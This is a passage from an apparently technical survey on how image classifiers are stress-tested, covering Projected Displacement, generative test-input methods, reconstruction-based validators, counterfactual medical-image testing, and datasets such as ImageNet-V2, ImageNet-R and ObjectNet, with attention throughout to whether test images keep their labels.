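People can find two images very alike and still put them in different classes. One short stroke turns a 3 into an 8. Two photographs of the same breed of dog, however, may differ in pose, background and lighting. The human judgements behind LPIPS and DreamSim contain little information about the boundaries between classes. For LPIPS, Zhang, Isola and colleagues chose small patches partly to reduce the influence of what a picture depicts. In DreamSim's data, all three pictures in a set came from the same category, so nobody had to weigh a difference in class against one in pose or colour.

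A better classifier does not necessarily give a better measure of similarity. The 2018 study found that, among networks similar to AlexNet, better classifiers also tended to match human similarity judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), which proposes a measure that needs no deep network, notes that later research found this relation can reverse.

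Small, deliberately chosen changes can also mislead neural distances, as they do the classifiers these distances help to test. Muthukumar and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened. An attack that makes two different-looking images appear close can let a mislabelled test image into the allowed set, while one that makes two nearly identical images appear far apart excludes a harmless change. A worst-case search is especially likely to exploit the first error.

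*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the images, and another measure that withstands small shifts. Both make the similarity estimate more reliable, but neither adds information about class.

The distance also depends on the network used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes computed it from the features of the classifier under attack. If a added stroke changes the digit but those features barely change, the distance may stay small, and the test then counts the old label as correct. For comparisons between classifiers, they used a separate AlexNet, which at least gives every classifier the same set of allowed perturbations.

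### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues (2025) based their measure on classes instead of similarity. They treat an image as a point with one coordinate per pixel value, and a change $\Delta$ as an arrow from that point. A direction $u$, written as an arrow of length 1, is unsafe at an image $x$ if moving far enough along it reaches an image of another class. Let $U(x)$ be the set of unsafe directions at $x$, and let $g(x,u)$ be the distance from $x$ along $u$ at which the class first changes.

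The measure asks how far $\Delta$ goes in each unsafe direction. The inner product $\langle \Delta, u \rangle$, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, gives the length of $\Delta$'s projection onto $u$. It is negative if the change leads away from the other class, and such values count as 0. Dividing by $g(x,u)$ turns this length into a share of the distance to the class border. The exact Projected Displacement is the largest such share:

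$$d^*(x, \Delta) = \sup_{u \in U(x)} \frac{\max(\langle \Delta, u \rangle,\ 0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Unlike a norm, this score can be high for a change and 0 for its exact opposite. The same change can also have different scores on different photographs.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that every label-changing $\Delta$ scores above 1. If $x + \Delta$ belongs to another class, the direction of $\Delta$ is itself unsafe. Call it $u$ and let $t$ be the length of $\Delta$. The projection of $\Delta$ onto its own direction is $t$, and the path must cross the class border before it reaches $x + \Delta$, so $g(x,u) < t$. Therefore

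$$d^*(x, \Delta) \geq \frac{t}{g(x,u)} > 1.$$

An allowed set with a bound of 1 thus contains no image of another class, so any failure within it is a mistake by the classifier. But the converse of the theorem is false, because a harmless change can also score above 1. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the only other class fills a disc of radius 1 around (4, 0). Moving right, the border is 3 units away. The change (3.5, 3.5) lands well outside the disc, but its projection to the right is 3.5, so it scores at least 3.5/3, or about 1.17. With a bound of 1, the exact measure would exclude this harmless change, and the allowed set would lose some variety.

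The theory also assumes that every possible image has a class, even an unrecognisable one, so a change that destroys the picture without moving it towards another class can still get a low score.

### Estimating the measure from training images

Nobody knows all the unsafe directions or the exact class borders, because that would require a labelling oracle for every possible image. Muthukumar and colleagues estimated them from labelled training photographs. If $\tilde{x}$ is a photograph of another class, the direction from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ must be unsafe. The border lies somewhere along the way, and they assumed that it lies at a fraction $\beta$ of the distance. This gives the practical score

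$$\hat{d}(x, \Delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \Delta,\ \tilde{x} - x \rangle,\ 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2}.$$

They set $\beta = 1/2$. With $\beta = 1$, replacing $x$ with $\tilde{x}$ would score exactly 1 if no other photograph gave a higher value. A perturbation that stopped just short of $\tilde{x}$ would then score less than 1, even though the picture still showed the other class. Comparing $x$ with every training photograph would take too long, so they kept $k = 50$ photographs from each class. The selection starts with a random photograph and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this leaves 49,950 photographs of other classes to compare with each $x$.

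In a simple example, an image has only two pixel values, and each can be any number. The original is $x = (0, 0)$, and the only known image of another class is $(4, 0)$. The distance between them is 4, so the assumed border is halfway between them, 2 units to the right of $x$.

| Change | L2 size | Projection to the right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
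| (1, 5) | 5.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (−3, 0) | 3.0 | −3, counted as 0 | 0 |

The change (1, 5) is the largest in the table, but most of it is at right angles to the direction of the other class. The smallest change, (2, 0), scores highest because all of it is in that direction.

A bound of 1 allows every change whose first coordinate is at most 2, so the allowed set has a flat border. Each additional image of another class adds another flat border, and the allowed set is the region inside all of them. This set is convex, which makes it easier to search than a set bounded by LPIPS or DreamSim. If a search reaches (3, 5), which scores 1.5, dividing both coordinates by 1.5 gives the allowed change (2, 3.33). A slower method finds the nearest allowed change, (2, 5).

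The guarantee does not hold for this estimate. If an image of another class lies at (1, 5) but isn't in the sample, its score in the table is still 0.5, and a mislabelled test image enters the set. Adding a known image of another class at (0, 10) would raise the score of (1, 5) to 1, because the assumed border in that direction would then be 5 units away. The allowed set therefore depends on which training images the tester keeps.

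For photographs, the gap could be large. The projection of a change can't be longer than the change, so the score is at most $\|\Delta\|_2/(\beta D)$, where $D$ is the L2 distance to the nearest selected photograph of another class. If $D$ were 130, which Gaziv and colleagues give as the typical distance between two natural photographs, a change of size 30 could score at most 30/65, or 0.46. Yet in their 2023 experiment, changes of this size often led people to choose a different animal group. Some selected photographs will be closer than average, but a change of size 30 could score above 1 only if one of them were within 60 of the original. A bound of 1 would probably admit many of these label-changing images.

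### The test with 150 corruption settings

Muthukumar and colleagues compared Projected Displacement with the L2, L-infinity and DreamSim measures on ImageNet. They applied 30 types of corruption from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, each at five severities, to 5,000 photographs and counted the results as label-preserving. For label-changing examples, they replaced one photograph with another from a different class.

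Many corruptions were as large in L-infinity distance as these replacements, so no L-infinity bound could exclude the replacements and keep most of the corruptions. Bounds on DreamSim and Projected Displacement could do both. The researchers set the bounds at 0.25 for DreamSim and 1 for Projected Displacement, each about half the replacements' average score. Projected Displacement did this without human similarity judgements or a large pretrained network.

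Their results for one photograph of a lionfish show how the measures differ. All corruptions in this table are at the test's highest severity, and the L2 values are scaled down.

| Change | L-infinity | L2, rescaled | DreamSim | Projected Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of another class | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
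| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

Gaussian noise is almost as large as the replacement under L-infinity, but its Projected Displacement is well below 1. Noise shifts pixel values in random directions, so little of the change is towards any particular photograph. Brightening scores 1.41, probably because it moves every pixel towards the many photographs that are lighter overall. A Projected Displacement bound of 1 would exclude this brightened lionfish, even though brightening is one of the clearest examples of a harmless change that a norm bound excludes.

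A similar problem appears with the altered photographs of a rose hip. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, the conference version of the same work, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues give scores of 0.38 for stronger colours, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for the version that changed class. The order is right, but a bound of 1 would exclude the motion-blurred photograph, in which the fruit is still recognisable.

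Replacing a whole photograph is also easy to detect. In the lionfish example, even L2 gives the replacement a larger value than every corruption. Small edits that change the class, such as the one that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple, are harder to detect and more relevant, but the experiment included none. The procedure for choosing $k$ also requires a score above 1 when one training photograph replaces another, so it tunes the estimate to the same kind of change that the experiment later uses.

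No one checked that the corruptions had preserved the labels. Muthukumar and colleagues call them "known safe perturbations", but also write that severe digital and weather corruptions tend to remove most of the signal. A high score for a photograph with severe fog correctly keeps it out of the test if the object has become unrecognisable, but is a mistake if people can still name the object. These cases can't be distinguished without human labels, so the experiment shows that the measure separates most corruptions from replaced photographs, but not how well it separates label-preserving changes from all others.

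### Robust accuracy under the new bound

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. They attacked each within an L-infinity bound of 16/255, four times the leaderboard's bound, and then adjusted the resulting images to also satisfy a Projected Displacement bound.

| Classifier | Accuracy, L-infinity only | Accuracy, both bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
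| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Every score rose, and XCiT-L12 overtook ViT-S-ConvStem. The researchers took the increase as a sign that the new bound had removed label-changing images, but adding any second constraint shrinks the allowed set, so worst-case accuracy can't fall. The attack may also have become weaker, because it searched for errors under the L-infinity bound alone and then moved the images inside the new one. The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for the new bound would often give lower and more accurate scores.

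They tried two refinements. One counts only changes to the pixels of the main object, which a program outlines automatically. In one example, this reduced the score of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The other gives more weight to changes towards closely related classes, such as from one breed of hound to another. Neither refinement changed any classifier's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

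The bound in this test was also far tighter than the theorem's. The researchers' definition limits both measures by the same number, so Projected Displacement had to stay below 16/255, or about 0.06. With $\beta = 1/2$, a change could cover only about 3% of the distance towards any selected photograph of another class. A bound of 1 would have added little to the L-infinity limit, since an L-infinity change of 16/255 has an L2 size of at most 24.3 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Such a change could score above 1 only if a selected photograph lay within an L2 distance of about 49 from the original.

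Combining the two bounds also allows less variety in the test than the L-infinity bound alone, even though Projected Displacement was meant to admit large harmless changes. A more direct test would search for errors with a Projected Displacement score of at most 1 as the only constraint, then ask people to label the images it found.

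## Producing test images with generative models

A generative model limits what kind of image a test can produce, whereas norms and perceptual distances limit how far the test can change an image. The model is a neural network that learns from a collection of pictures to make new ones like them, so changing its inputs usually gives another plausible picture, perhaps with a different pose, shape or background. Norm bounds exclude most of these changes, and lists of corruptions rarely include them. The risk is that the new picture is plausible but shows another class.

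### From a short code to a picture

A generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into an image $g(z)$. The code usually contains far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. In their 2024 comparison, Maryam and colleagues used one generator that makes a photograph from 128 numbers, which their classifier receives as input in the form of 150,528 pixel values.

The comparison covered three types of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into codes and rebuild the images from them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt.

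Suppose a digit generator's code had only two numbers, one for slant and one for how far the left side of a 3 is closed. Raising the first makes the 3 more slanted, while raising the second turns it into an 8. Both images look like ordinary handwriting, but only the slanted 3 keeps its original label.

A tester can change the code, the intermediate features the generator computes, or the weights it learned in training.

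### Searching the latent code

The search that Maryam and colleagues used starts from a code whose image the classifier gets right and makes 25 slightly different copies. It decodes each one and calculates the classifier's lead for the original class $y$:

$$\text{lead}(x') = \sigma_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} \sigma_i(x').$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$. If the classifier gives 0.60 to 3 and 0.30 to 8, the lead is 0.30. The search keeps the ten codes with the smallest leads, joins parts of them to make new codes, and adds random noise $\epsilon$ multiplied by a step size $\delta$:

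$$z' = z + \delta\,\epsilon.$$

If a round makes no progress, the step doubles. The search stops after 250 rounds or when the lead turns negative, for example at 0.45 for 3 and 0.48 for 8.

This loop doesn't check an image's true class, so each generator depends on another safeguard. The VAE starts from the code of a real test image, on the assumption that nearby codes produce images of the same class. The GAN receives the class as an extra input, and the diffusion model receives a prompt that names it. The search also keeps every code within the range of values seen in training, which helps avoid broken images but doesn't ensure that they stay in one class.

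The guidance scale is a setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt, and higher values make it follow more closely. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 during the search, so the prompt was a weaker safeguard while the search was changing the image.

*Mimicry*, a generator described in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), moves a picture towards the class the classifier ranks second. It generates examples of that class and mixes their features into the picture's code. This changes the classifier's answer efficiently, but it can also change a person's answer, which may explain why Mimicry kept only 29% of labels when Weissl and colleagues tested it in 2026.

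### Changing features inside the generator

A GAN builds a picture in layers. Early layers mostly determine shape and layout, and later ones determine texture and edges. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, altered the features at chosen layers. If $a_{i-1}$ are the features entering layer $g_i$, the altered output is

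$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i.$$

The method multiplies each feature's change $p_i$ by $\sigma_i$, the feature's usual spread, so a feature that normally varies by 0.1 moves a tenth as far as one that varies by 1. It gradually raises the limit on the total change until the classifier outputs a randomly chosen wrong class. In one case, the classifier labelled a picture of a volcano as a goldfish after the method darkened the sky and added a lava eruption and new rocks in the foreground.

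The method tries to preserve each image's class by finding a small change that is enough to mislead the classifier. Dunn and colleagues did not trust this alone, so they had five people vote on the pictures before and after the change. On average, the voters rejected 53 of the 192 unaltered pictures, more than a quarter, because they did not show the intended class.

A fixed limit on the change could replace the voters, but Dunn and colleagues found that it had the same trade-off as a norm bound. Raising the limit admitted more images whose correct label had changed, and lowering it excluded usable images.

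The extra variety exposed a weakness that norm-bounded tests can't detect. This table gives the average size of the change that made the classifier predict the chosen wrong class, so higher numbers mean a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Early layers (shape, layout) | Late layers (texture, edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50 trained on L2 attacks | 33 | 141 |
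| ResNet50 trained on L-infinity attacks | 29 | 102 |

Training ResNet50 on norm-bounded attacks made it far harder to mislead with changes to texture but much easier to mislead with changes to shape. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such training makes a network ignore fine detail, so it depends more on coarse features, including unreliable ones.

### Tuning the generator's weights

Adversarial Pivotal Tuning starts from a real photograph. In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022), Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues first searched for the latent code from which the generator best reproduces the photograph. They then fixed that code and adjusted the generator's weights to keep the image close to the photograph, make the classifier assign it a random wrong class, and make the discriminator classify it as real.

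The process stops when a combination of LPIPS and pixel distance reaches a limit, normally 0.2. The method therefore still depends on a distance limit to protect the label, but the changes it makes within that limit are realistic. For example, it removed a mantis's eye, recoloured a crab's tail and erased the writing on an airship.

In a study with 25 people and 40 photographs, people correctly labelled 95% of the originals and 90% of the altered versions. People correctly labelled 12.5% of the images from another method, which changed only the latent code of the same generator. A short code can't reproduce every detail of a particular photograph, and changing the code further can replace the subject.

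The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. The 90% figure comes from a study in which only 13 of the 40 altered pictures fooled the classifier, whereas Maryam and colleagues showed people only apparent failures, which are more likely to include images whose class has changed.

A looser distance limit gave more variety. When Christensen and colleagues made five versions of each photograph, the average perceptual distance between the versions rose from 0.15 at a limit of 0.1 to 0.4 at a limit of 0.4. At higher limits the method could remove a butterfly's antennae, but the pictures lost detail and their labels were more likely to change.

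HyNeA (Weissl et al., 2026) also trains weights. It leaves a diffusion model unchanged and attaches a copy of some of its layers, which it trains separately for each test image. The training rewards images that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and penalises pixel distance from the first generated image. This penalty and the class given to the diffusion model help keep the image in its original class but don't guarantee it.

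HyNeA fooled all three ImageNet classifiers in every case. Its images were more varied than Mimicry's, scoring 0.18 to 0.19 against about 0.15 on a measure based on another network's features, so its higher rate of label preservation did not come from making near-identical images. But the human survey covered only 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and four from GIFTbench. With so few images, GIFTbench's 46% label preservation rate is unreliable.

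### Five generators on three datasets

The 2022 study by Riccio and Tonella is still useful for comparison because it tested generative methods alongside simpler ones. DeepXplore alters pixels directly with patches and brightness changes, and DLFuzz does so with faint noise. Sinvad adds noise to a latent code. Feature Perturbations is the method of Dunn and colleagues. DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points.

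Each generator produced 100 images from 5s in MNIST and 100 from 5s in SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from the ImageNet class "pizza". The classifier under test misclassified every image. Two of 220 assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella excluded those where the two disagreed about whether the image showed a valid class. In the table, the first figure is the share of images that people recognised, and the second is the share of those recognised images that kept the original label.

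| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

On MNIST, the two generative methods made digits that people could nearly always read, but over 40% of them were no longer 5s. DLFuzz kept 99% of labels because its changes were small, but they also added little variety. DeepXplore sometimes brightened or darkened a digit until the image was almost blank.

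Few usable tests remained for house numbers. Assessors agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 images showed a digit, but only about six of those (9%) kept their labels. Even DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, kept only half its labels on this dataset. House-number photographs are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, and the two assessors often disagreed. Without a comparable figure for unaltered photographs, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the generators.

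DeepJanus depends heavily on a suitable description of the image. It describes images with curves, which work well for MNIST's white digits on black, and 93% of its MNIST images kept their label. On house numbers, the same description produced black-and-white outlines, and only 9% of them kept their label.

The ImageNet results look better but come from small samples. Feature Perturbations kept all 20 labels, but a method that preserves labels 86% of the time would also keep all 20 in about one test out of twenty. For Sinvad, the assessors agreed on ten images, of which six were recognisable and five still showed pizza. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Feature Perturbations did better because it kept the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

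### Why reconstruction-based validators miss a change of class

The two automatic checks in Riccio and Tonella's study were programs called SelfOracle and DAIV. Each trains a VAE on the classifier's own training images and then uses it to compress and rebuild a new one. Familiar images usually come back almost unchanged, while unfamiliar ones come back distorted. With $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, a simple validator accepts an image if

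$$\|x' - D(E(x'))\|^2 \leq \tau.$$

SelfOracle sets the threshold $\tau$ from the errors on training images, so that it would reject only 0.01% of those images. DAIV uses a related measure that also accounts for the VAE's uncertainty, and chooses the threshold that best separates training images from pictures of something else, such as clothing for a digit classifier.

The formula includes neither the original image $x$ nor its label $y$. One of Sinvad's images started as a 5 but looked like a 1 to the assessors. A VAE trained on house numbers, including thousands of 1s, can reconstruct this image well, so the validator accepts it. The result would be the same if the image had started as a 1.

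These validators agreed with people about 78% of the time, but only on whether an image was recognisable. Even for that purpose, the figure overstates how well they work, because on ImageNet both accepted every image, including all six that people rejected. A program that accepted everything would have matched their average accuracy of 87%.

A VAE trained on varied photographs learns so many textures and edges that it can rebuild a meaningless patchwork of them, and so accept it as valid. On simple datasets it makes the opposite error and rejects valid images, such as DeepXplore's readable digits on greyish backgrounds. Detecting a change of class requires a person or trained model that can recognise the classes.

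### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

Riccio and Tonella's tools differed in their search methods as well as their generators. Maryam and colleagues removed this difference in 2024 by running the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They tried two starting step sizes, one ten times as large as the other, and again showed the apparent failures to people. The table gives the share of recognisable images that kept their label, with the counts in brackets.

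| Dataset and step | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 100% (2 of 2) | 83% (5 of 6) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| MNIST, large | 49% (36 of 73) | 63% (42 of 67) | 34% (12 of 35) |
| SVHN, small | 41% (7 of 17) | 45% (5 of 11) | 58% (15 of 26) |
| SVHN, large | 31% (8 of 26) | 50% (15 of 30) | 18% (4 of 22) |
| CIFAR-10, small | 29% (5 of 17) | 19% (4 of 21) | 62% (29 of 47) |
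| CIFAR-10, large | 33% (4 of 12) | 23% (5 of 22) | 69% (37 of 54) |
| Teddy bears, small | 82% (9 of 11) | 37% (23 of 63) | 49% (39 of 79) |
| Teddy bears, large | 64% (9 of 14) | 32% (23 of 71) | 56% (46 of 82) |
| Pizzas, small | 91% (21 of 23) | 47% (36 of 77) | 93% (65 of 70) |
| Pizzas, large | 75% (15 of 20) | 51% (44 of 86) | 86% (63 of 73) |

Across all these runs, the search reported 1,819 failures, but the assessors confirmed that the image still showed its original class in only 634 of them (35%).

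No type of generator was best for every kind of image. The diffusion model did well on CIFAR-10 and pizzas but poorly on handwritten digits, perhaps because it was trained on colour images and had to adapt to greyscale. The VAE's high rates for teddy bears and pizzas are based on only a few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 and 25 of its 100 starting images, respectively.

The diffusion model also had an advantage in the ImageNet comparison, because Maryam and colleagues gave it extra training on teddy bears and pizzas separately, whereas the GAN had learned many classes together. Extra training on pizzas alone may make a generator less likely to drift towards another class. This can't be the whole explanation, because only about half the teddy bear images kept their labels after the same kind of training.

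Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harmed labels. In the table, the rate falls in eight of the 15 comparisons and rises in seven. This may be partly because the search doubles a small step after every round without progress, so after four such rounds the step exceeds the large starting step. The experiment therefore compared two starting step sizes more than it compared two fixed amounts of change.

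### Trading variety for valid images

Some generators have a setting that directly limits how unusual their pictures can be. Truncation moves every latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w}).$$

If one number in the code is 5 and its average is 2, setting $\psi$ to 0.6 changes the number to $2 + 0.6 \times 3 = 3.8$. Setting $\psi$ to 1 leaves the number unchanged, and lower values of $\psi$ give more typical pictures.

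In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) applied truncation to Mimicry. For each setting they collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer, and two people decided whether each was a valid example of its original class. The researchers measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between the valid images.

| Setting | MNIST, valid | MNIST, variety | CIFAR-10, valid | CIFAR-10, variety |
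|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| $\psi = 0.8$ | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |
| Adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 52% | 0.421 |

Moderate truncation raised the share of valid images and reduced variety, as expected if unusual codes more often produce unclear images. Each setting had only 25 images, so 44% and 80% correspond to 11 and 20 images, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, 92% were already valid without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

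The adaptive version lowers $\psi$ for each image separately, and only until the image passes automatic checks. On MNIST it gave the most variety and still had a higher validity rate than no truncation, but on CIFAR-10 it did not improve validity. Truncation also doesn't take the class boundary into account, so a code halfway to the average may be safer for most images but still lie on the wrong side of the boundary for some.

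### Counterfactual stress testing in medical imaging

A hospital that buys a new scanner may have few labelled images from it for testing whether its classifier still works. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a generator that changes only chosen attributes, such as scanner type or the patient's recorded sex.

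They began with a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. In theirs, scanner type and recorded sex both affect a chest X-ray's appearance, but not each other. A VAE then learned to describe each image by these attributes $a$ and by a latent code $u$ for everything else. To simulate another scanner, the model works out $u$ from a real image, replaces $a$ with the new value $a'$ and decodes the result:

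$$x' = g(a', u).$$

Because $u$ stays the same, the patient's anatomy and any signs of disease should not change, so the original label should still apply. This is also an average-case test, so it involves no search that would tend to select images whose labels have changed.

Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one make of scanner, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real X-rays from the other. They then checked whether generated images predicted the change in performance. They ran similar experiments with recorded sex, with sex and scanner together, and with mammogram scanners, where the task was to grade breast density. For comparison, they tried simple changes to contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur, each at one fixed strength.

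| Change | Correlation with real results, generated images | Best simple change | Generated images got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The generated images predicted the overall effect of a new scanner better than the simple changes did. Performance fell on Philips X-rays and rose on IDC ones, and the generated images reproduced both effects. For Philips, their average error on the performance score was 0.017, against at least 0.041 for the simple changes. For IDC, blur did about as well as the generated images. On mammograms, the method underestimated the large drop for one scanner, the Senograph 2000D.

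The high correlation for scanners doesn't show that the method can pick the best classifier for a given scanner. The correlation combines 18 results, nine for each make, and the effects for the two makes are opposite. A rank correlation that compares every pair of results was only 0.49. Of the 153 pairs, 81 contain one result from each make, so a method that separated the makes perfectly but ordered the classifiers within each at random would have a rank correlation of about 81/153, or 0.53. The rank correlations for recorded sex (0.70) and for both attributes together (0.83) were higher, but they also combine separate groups.

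Label preservation depends on the generative model separating the scanner's effects from the disease. In the test data, pneumonia was about three times as common on one make of scanner as on the other (6.1% against 2.0%). If the training data had a similar imbalance, the model could have learned signs of pneumonia as part of a scanner's look, and changing the scanner could then add or remove those signs. Stammel and colleagues left checks by radiologists to future work.

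The method's design also keeps the variety of its images narrow. The image model was trained on X-rays from both makes of scanner, although this training did not require disease labels. The method can therefore reduce the number of labelled images that a hospital has to collect from a new scanner, but it can't simulate a scanner for which nobody has any images.

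## Collecting new photographs and rendering three-dimensional scenes

A generative model can only produce images like those it has learned from, and some of its images may not show the intended class. Testers can also get variety by collecting new photographs or by rendering, in which software computes a picture from a three-dimensional model of an object. The label for a photograph comes from a person who looked at it or placed the object in front of the camera, and the label for a rendered picture comes from the object model.

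### ImageNet-V2 and the effect of strict labelling

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process that produced ImageNet's test photographs. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and a picture's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

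From the same pool, the team drew three test sets of ten pictures per class and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average accuracy compared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Workers selected them most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

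Demanding more agreement makes the labels safer, but it also removes pictures that classifiers find hard. Here it changed average accuracy by 14 points.

The first set became the standard ImageNet-V2. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in classifiers' accuracy on it to noise in the selection frequencies. Suppose workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear but only 30% of the new candidates are. A picture selected by eight out of ten workers then has an 86% chance of being clear if it comes from ImageNet, but a 41% chance if it is a new candidate. Matching pictures by their measured frequencies therefore gives the new set a larger share of unclear pictures than ImageNet has.

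Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 workers per picture and found averages of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

ImageNet-V2 adds little variety by design. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes it as a test that stays as close as possible to the training distribution.

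### ImageNet-R: drawings, toys and sculptures

ImageNet's original instructions excluded paintings and drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected such pictures for ImageNet-R, using searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Online workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students then checked that each picture had the right label and showed only one class. The set has 30,000 images from 200 classes. The team left out classes that are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which made the labels more reliable but narrowed the test.

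ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes and 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R. Newer models lose less accuracy on such images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs and found 410 single-class pictures of toys, drawings and similar objects. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, was 9.8 percentage points less accurate on these than its average for single-class pictures, while GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points below its own average.

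### ObjectNet: objects posed at random

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) fixed each label before anyone took the photograph. Online workers chose an object they had at home from a list of names. They then followed an app's randomly chosen instructions to put it in a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom, turn it to one of 50 orientations, and photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. As a result, ObjectNet includes chairs lying on their backs and other arrangements that people rarely photograph.

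The team checked all 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000. In 23% of cases, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. Checkers rejected only clear violations, to avoid removing pictures just because people found them hard. This protected variety but let some unrecognisable images through. Seven people named the objects correctly about 95% of the time, and their shared errors came mainly from unusual objects and uninformative viewpoints.

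ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. On these, classifiers were 40 to 45 points less accurate than on ImageNet, and ResNet-152 got 29% right. Part of the drop came from other objects in the picture, because a classifier that correctly names the table under a banana is marked wrong. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, cropped 18,574 photographs to the labelled object, which raised the accuracy of six networks by about 20 to 30 points. In one comparison, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

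Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points remained after cropping. Borji also found that some pictures had wrong labels, including some labelled "pillow" and "skirt", and that some objects were largely hidden by the hand holding them.

### How selecting mistakes also selects wrong labels

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. They downloaded pictures from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and a search engine, relying on users' tags for the initial labels. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each picture. The team discarded a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and finally chose clear, single-class pictures by hand.

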